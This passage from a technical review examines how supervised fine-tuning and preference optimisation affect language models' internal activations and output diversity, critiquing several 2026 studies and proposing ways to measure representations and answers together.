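If the rotation acted on the matrix's outputs instead of its inputs, as in $RW_0$, both concepts would turn together and their cosine would stay at 0. Doubling $W_0$ would double its singular values but leave the cosine unchanged. Singular values can't show whether concepts have converged, because they measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, not which concepts lie along the stretched directions. Effective rank has the same limitation, as shown earlier.

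*GRRR* also gives evidence that such rearrangements matter for performance. It splits each update into a part that only rescales the original singular values and a part that mixes the original directions or uses new ones. Removing the rescaling part left the average mathematics score within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's in 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped. The exception, a 1.5B model trained on a much larger model's reasoning, lost 20 points.

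RL updates that followed SFT were nearly perpendicular to the SFT updates, and half of them slightly reversed the SFT change. This is some evidence that successive stages don't keep pushing activations along the same directions. But the comparison is between SFT and RL, not between two SFT stages, and different weight updates could still move activations in similar ways.

### High cosines between activations and changing features

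Even direct measurements of activations can miss changes if the measure is too coarse. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use. For the same text, the cosine similarity between activations before and after SFT never fell below 0.96. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the resulting feature strengths. The table shows the results for layer 22 at the end of training.

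| Task | Cosine between activations | Cosine between feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

As with the role vectors, a large common component can keep cosine similarity high even when training completely changes the rest of an activation. If the common component is five times as long as the rest, replacing the rest with an unrelated vector of the same length still gives a cosine of 0.96.

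But the feature strengths could exaggerate the change. This kind of autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless its signal exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop in the signal from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. Many such small changes could greatly lower the cosine between the two lists. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop in cosine is specific to SFT.

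An autoencoder fitted to the original model can also miss changes, because its dictionary may have no entry for a new feature. If the new feature is at right angles to everything in the dictionary, the strengths of the old features may not change, and the addition then appears only in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. If the new feature partly overlaps with old ones, it may show up as a change in their strengths and be mistaken for reweighting. Researchers who use such a dictionary should therefore report the reconstruction error before and after training.

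The original model in Chopra's study was already instruction-tuned, so these results apply to further fine-tuning on narrow tasks, not to the step from a base model to an assistant.

A dictionary trained on several checkpoints together can represent features that first appear in later checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one dictionary for the base model and all the RL checkpoints, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout. Adding the features associated with RL to the base model's activations recovered about 80% of the improvement from RL. The paper takes this as evidence that RL mainly brings out abilities the model already had. The base model can evidently use these features, but some of them could still be new, because the dictionary was also trained on the RL checkpoints.

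## What uniform answers say about representations

A language model's answers can become uniform while the activations behind them stay varied. Instruct models usually give less varied answers than base models, which suggests, but does not establish, that they might also represent concepts less distinctly. Researchers often cite *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, by Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), as evidence that alignment reduces conceptual diversity, but the study measured only answers.

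### Simulated populations

Murthy and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can stand in for a group of people in psychology experiments. People's answers vary because one person may answer differently on different occasions and because different people may have different concepts. To separate these two sources of variation, the researchers simulated many individuals with one model, either by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, or by putting a different text before each individual's questions. This text was a short description of a person, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, or such a sentence with its words shuffled.

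In the first task, 150 simulated individuals each named a colour for 199 words, twice per word. For individual $s$, let $I_s$ be the distance between the two colours they chose for a word, and $P_s$ the average distance between their colours and other people's. The diversity score for the word is

$$d=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{|I_s-P_s|}{\sqrt2}.$$

The two distances should be about equal if everyone shares the same loose association, and $I_s$ should be smaller if each person has a firm association of their own. Real people averaged 15.82, and every model scored lower.

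As printed, the formula doesn't fully separate these cases. Suppose half the population always picks one colour and the other half always picks another, 100 units away. Then $I_s$ is 0 and $P_s$ is about 50, which gives a score of about 35. If everyone instead picks one of the two colours at random each time, all individuals have the same concept, but each $I_s$ is either 0 or 100, so the absolute difference is still about 50 and the score is still about 35. Averaging $I_s$ over individuals before subtracting would give 0, as intended. If the study used the formula as printed, a low score may mean only that the answers varied little.

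In the second task, individuals answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The target words were ten animals and ten US politicians, with 36 questions each, so an individual's answers for one target form a list of 36 zeros and ones. A clustering model called the Chinese restaurant process then groups similar lists without fixing the number of groups in advance. Before taking the answers into account, it places the $n$-th individual in an existing group of $m$ members with probability $m/(n-1+\alpha)$ and in a new group with probability $\alpha/(n-1+\alpha)$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes new groups more likely. It then combines these probabilities with how well the individual's answers fit each group. The result is the probability that the population has more than one concept of the target. For real people, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

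Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been aligned through preference optimisation, using feedback from people or another model. The aligned models generally had lower diversity, except in the Gemma pair at higher temperatures. Alignment lowered the probability of more than one concept by 0.079 on average, and lowered the colour score by 0.495, which is about 3% of the human score if both are in the same units.

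Most of the models without alignment had already been through SFT. The only base model, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that the study dropped it from both tasks. The results therefore mainly concern preference optimisation and can't show what SFT does to a base model.

The study's claims about what happens inside the models are based only on their answers, not on measured activations. When only the temperature varies, all the simulated individuals receive the same prompt, so the model computes the same activations for each of them until it samples the first token. Any differences between these individuals come from random sampling. Different personas do produce different activations, but the study doesn't show how different.

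### Where Olmo 3 loses output diversity

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks. A separate model turned each answer into a vector, and they measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the same prompt. These vectors represent the finished text, not Olmo's activations. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

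| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT, where the example answers came from only two models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, at 38% of the base value, and its own round of SFT, which used data from more sources, raised diversity to 62%. SFT can therefore make answers more or less varied, apparently depending on the data. DPO then removed much more diversity from the Instruct line than from the Think line, which had less left after SFT.

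The two lines also differ in whether the training examples include written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues tested part of this difference by making the Think models answer without reasoning. Accuracy fell but diversity didn't recover, so writing out reasoning when answering is not the cause. This test doesn't separate the effect of the training data's sources from the effect of its reasoning traces.

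Some of the loss of diversity comes from wrong answers disappearing. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 57 to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming test. Wording can also become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

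*Is Convergence Inevitable?* includes Tülu 3.1 8B, the model in which Li and colleagues found that effective rank rises during SFT and DPO and falls during RLVR. The average cosine similarity between the model's answers to the same question rose from 0.71 to 0.80 during DPO and was 0.81 after RLVR. So the answers became more alike during DPO, while the activations spread over more dimensions, and their similarity barely changed during RLVR, while the activations narrowed. The comparison isn't controlled, because answer similarity was measured on open-ended questions and effective rank on web pages, but it gives no reason to treat output diversity as a proxy for effective rank.

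### Whether SFT creates uniformity or reveals it

SFT may create the similarity between answers or only reveal preferences that the base model already had. To find out which, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked for metaphors about five topics that the 30 metaphors didn't cover. For four of the topics, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt. None of these images appeared in the training metaphors.

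The study then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. The metaphor's image appeared in 48 to 92% of answers when it was the model's most common image, but in only 1 to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model didn't adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

Base models could also give uniform answers without further training. When asked to complete a sentence about time, they used many different metaphors. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of Olmo 3 7B's compared it to a thief.

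The study concludes that SFT can reveal and amplify uniformity but not introduce it. The first claim is well supported, at least for metaphors, but saying that SFT can't introduce uniformity is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, and real SFT datasets have up to millions of examples. Base models' preferences may also come partly from assistant-like text in pretraining, which the developers of Olmo 3 added deliberately.

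A controlled experiment in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, by Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), shows more directly that the SFT data matters. They fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the model wrote stories on a wider range of topics when its training stories covered more topics. These findings are compatible if pretraining largely determines which answers a model favours and the SFT data determines how strongly it favours them.

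With the metaphor prompts, the same weights gave varied or uniform answers depending on a few words in the prompt, so uniform answers don't show that a model has lost its representations of other answers.

### Recovering and preserving other perspectives

If the alternatives are still in the model, a suitable prompt might bring them out. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end, using SFT for all three and also DPO or reinforcement learning for some.

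Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. At first they could still give the opposite answer when told to, but further training weakened this ability. The models also became worse at identifying which answer expressed the opposing view, mostly on the same questions. Losing access to a perspective is therefore a separate change that comes after the model stops choosing that perspective by default.

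Dierking and colleagues reversed even this loss in Llama 3.1 by briefly training the model to identify which answer matched which view. On new questions, its success rate at both identifying and giving the requested answer rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default preference mostly remained. The fast recovery suggests that the model still represented the difference but had stopped using it. However, the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so the model may partly have learned how to handle this type of question. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could also still argue for it in their own words.

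Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of diversity by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it. They pretrained models on documents with short tags for features such as topic, location and people. During SFT, each example answer also had tags, but the training loss excluded them, so training didn't directly change which tags the model preferred. Given a prompt, the finished model first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

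The table shows the diversity of stories from the model with 2.5 billion parameters, measured as the average entropy of eight attributes such as genre and location.

| Model | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
| Training with tags | 8.30 |
| Same tagged model, answering without tags | 7.01 |

Training with tags closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, with nearly the same average accuracy on standard benchmarks. The last two rows come from the same weights. Without tags, the model's stories were nearly as uniform as after ordinary SFT, even though it could still generate varied tags. Part of the drop could be because the model had learned to answer only after tags. Still, the result shows that a model can retain a wide range of possibilities that don't appear in its direct answers.

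### How varied activations produce uniform answers

Output diversity depends on how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers to one prompt, while effective rank depends on how activations differ between prompts. Post-training can change either without changing the other.

Prompts with very different activations can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model can either refuse or comply, and its output matrix has the rows $(1,0)$ for refusing and $(-1,0)$ for complying. A request about theft has the final activation $(2,3)$ and one about deceit has $(2,-3)$. Their cosine is −0.38, and a probe could distinguish them by their second entry. But the output matrix uses only the first entry, so both requests get a score of 2 for refusal and −2 for compliance, and the model refuses each with a probability of 98%.

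For a single prompt, probability can concentrate on one answer while the alternatives remain available. Doubling the output matrix, as in the earlier example, has this effect but keeps the alternatives in the same order. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would then restore the original probabilities exactly.

Preference optimisation can produce this kind of concentration from a small difference in reward. In the optimal model under the older objective, the odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With a difference of 1 and $\beta=0.2$, this factor is about 148, so two equally likely answers become 99.3% and 0.7% likely. Small changes also compound over an answer. If a story involves five independent choices and the model makes the most common choice 60% of the time at each, 8% of stories contain all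 five of the most common choices. If the model makes the most common choice 90% of the time, 59% of stories do.

In practice, post-training does more than rescale the final scores. Springer and colleagues found that raising the temperature after ordinary SFT lowered story quality and, beyond a certain point, no longer made the stories more diverse. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, traced part of the concentration to earlier layers. They asked instruct models for a random digit or letter within a given range and measured the entropy of the probabilities over the permitted answers. Restoring layers 12 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B to their base weights raised this entropy while keeping at least 90% of the instruct model's probability of a permitted answer. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the best blocks to restore were longer and extended closer to the output. These results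 identify layers where post-training makes answers more uniform, but they don't show whether the activations in those layers also became less varied.

Similar activations can also produce different predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared activations for the same word with two meanings, such as a river bank and a financial bank. In all three models they tested, the activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more similar again near the end, where the predictions differed most. When they moved a late activation from one sentence to the other, the prediction moved with it. They had selected pairs with clearly different predictions, so the result does not show how common this is.

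### Measuring activations and answers together

To find out whether uniform answers reflect converging representations, researchers would need to measure the diversity of both on the same prompts after each stage of training. The personas from Murthy and colleagues would suit this if each answer were a single token, such as the label of one of two options. Researchers could then read the probabilities directly instead of sampling, and could avoid invalid answers from base models by comparing only the permitted answers.

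Let $p_i$ be the answer probabilities for persona $i$, $\bar p$ their average over $n$ personas, and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)+\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each persona, and the second is the difference between personas. If one persona prefers the first option with 90% probability and another prefers the second just as strongly, the terms are 0.33 and 0.37. If both are undecided, the terms are 0.69 and 0. The total is 0.69 in both cases, so only the second term shows whether the personas have different views. It also lacks the flaw in the colour score.

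Researchers could compare the second term with the distances between the personas' activations at the last token before the answer. As with framings, they should divide these distances by the distances between different questions. The table shows how to interpret a change from one training stage to the next.

| Distances between personas' activations | Differences between their answers | Most likely explanation |
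|---|---|---|
| No change | Shrink | Later layers make less use of the distinctions |
| Shrink | Shrink | The representations of the personas have converged |
| Shrink | No change | The distinctions that affect the answer have survived |

Repeating the measurement at every layer would show where the differences disappear. The logit lens can add the predictions at each layer. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation $h_\ell$:

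$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that earlier layers may arrange information differently from what the output step expects. A flat prediction in a middle layer is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a preference there.

Distances between activations alone can't show whether the model uses a distinction, since the activations may differ only because the persona descriptions contain different words. Researchers could test this by moving an activation from one persona's prompt to another's, as Scott and colleagues did with ambiguous words. If the distance is the same in both models but the answer changes only in the base model and not in the instruct model, post-training has made the output less sensitive to a distinction that is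 still present.

The models that Dierking and colleagues trained would allow an even simpler test. Researchers could train a probe to identify which view an answer expresses, using activations from just before the brief recovery training, when the model could no longer do so. High accuracy on new topics, relative to a probe trained only on word counts, would show that the distinction had survived in the activations.
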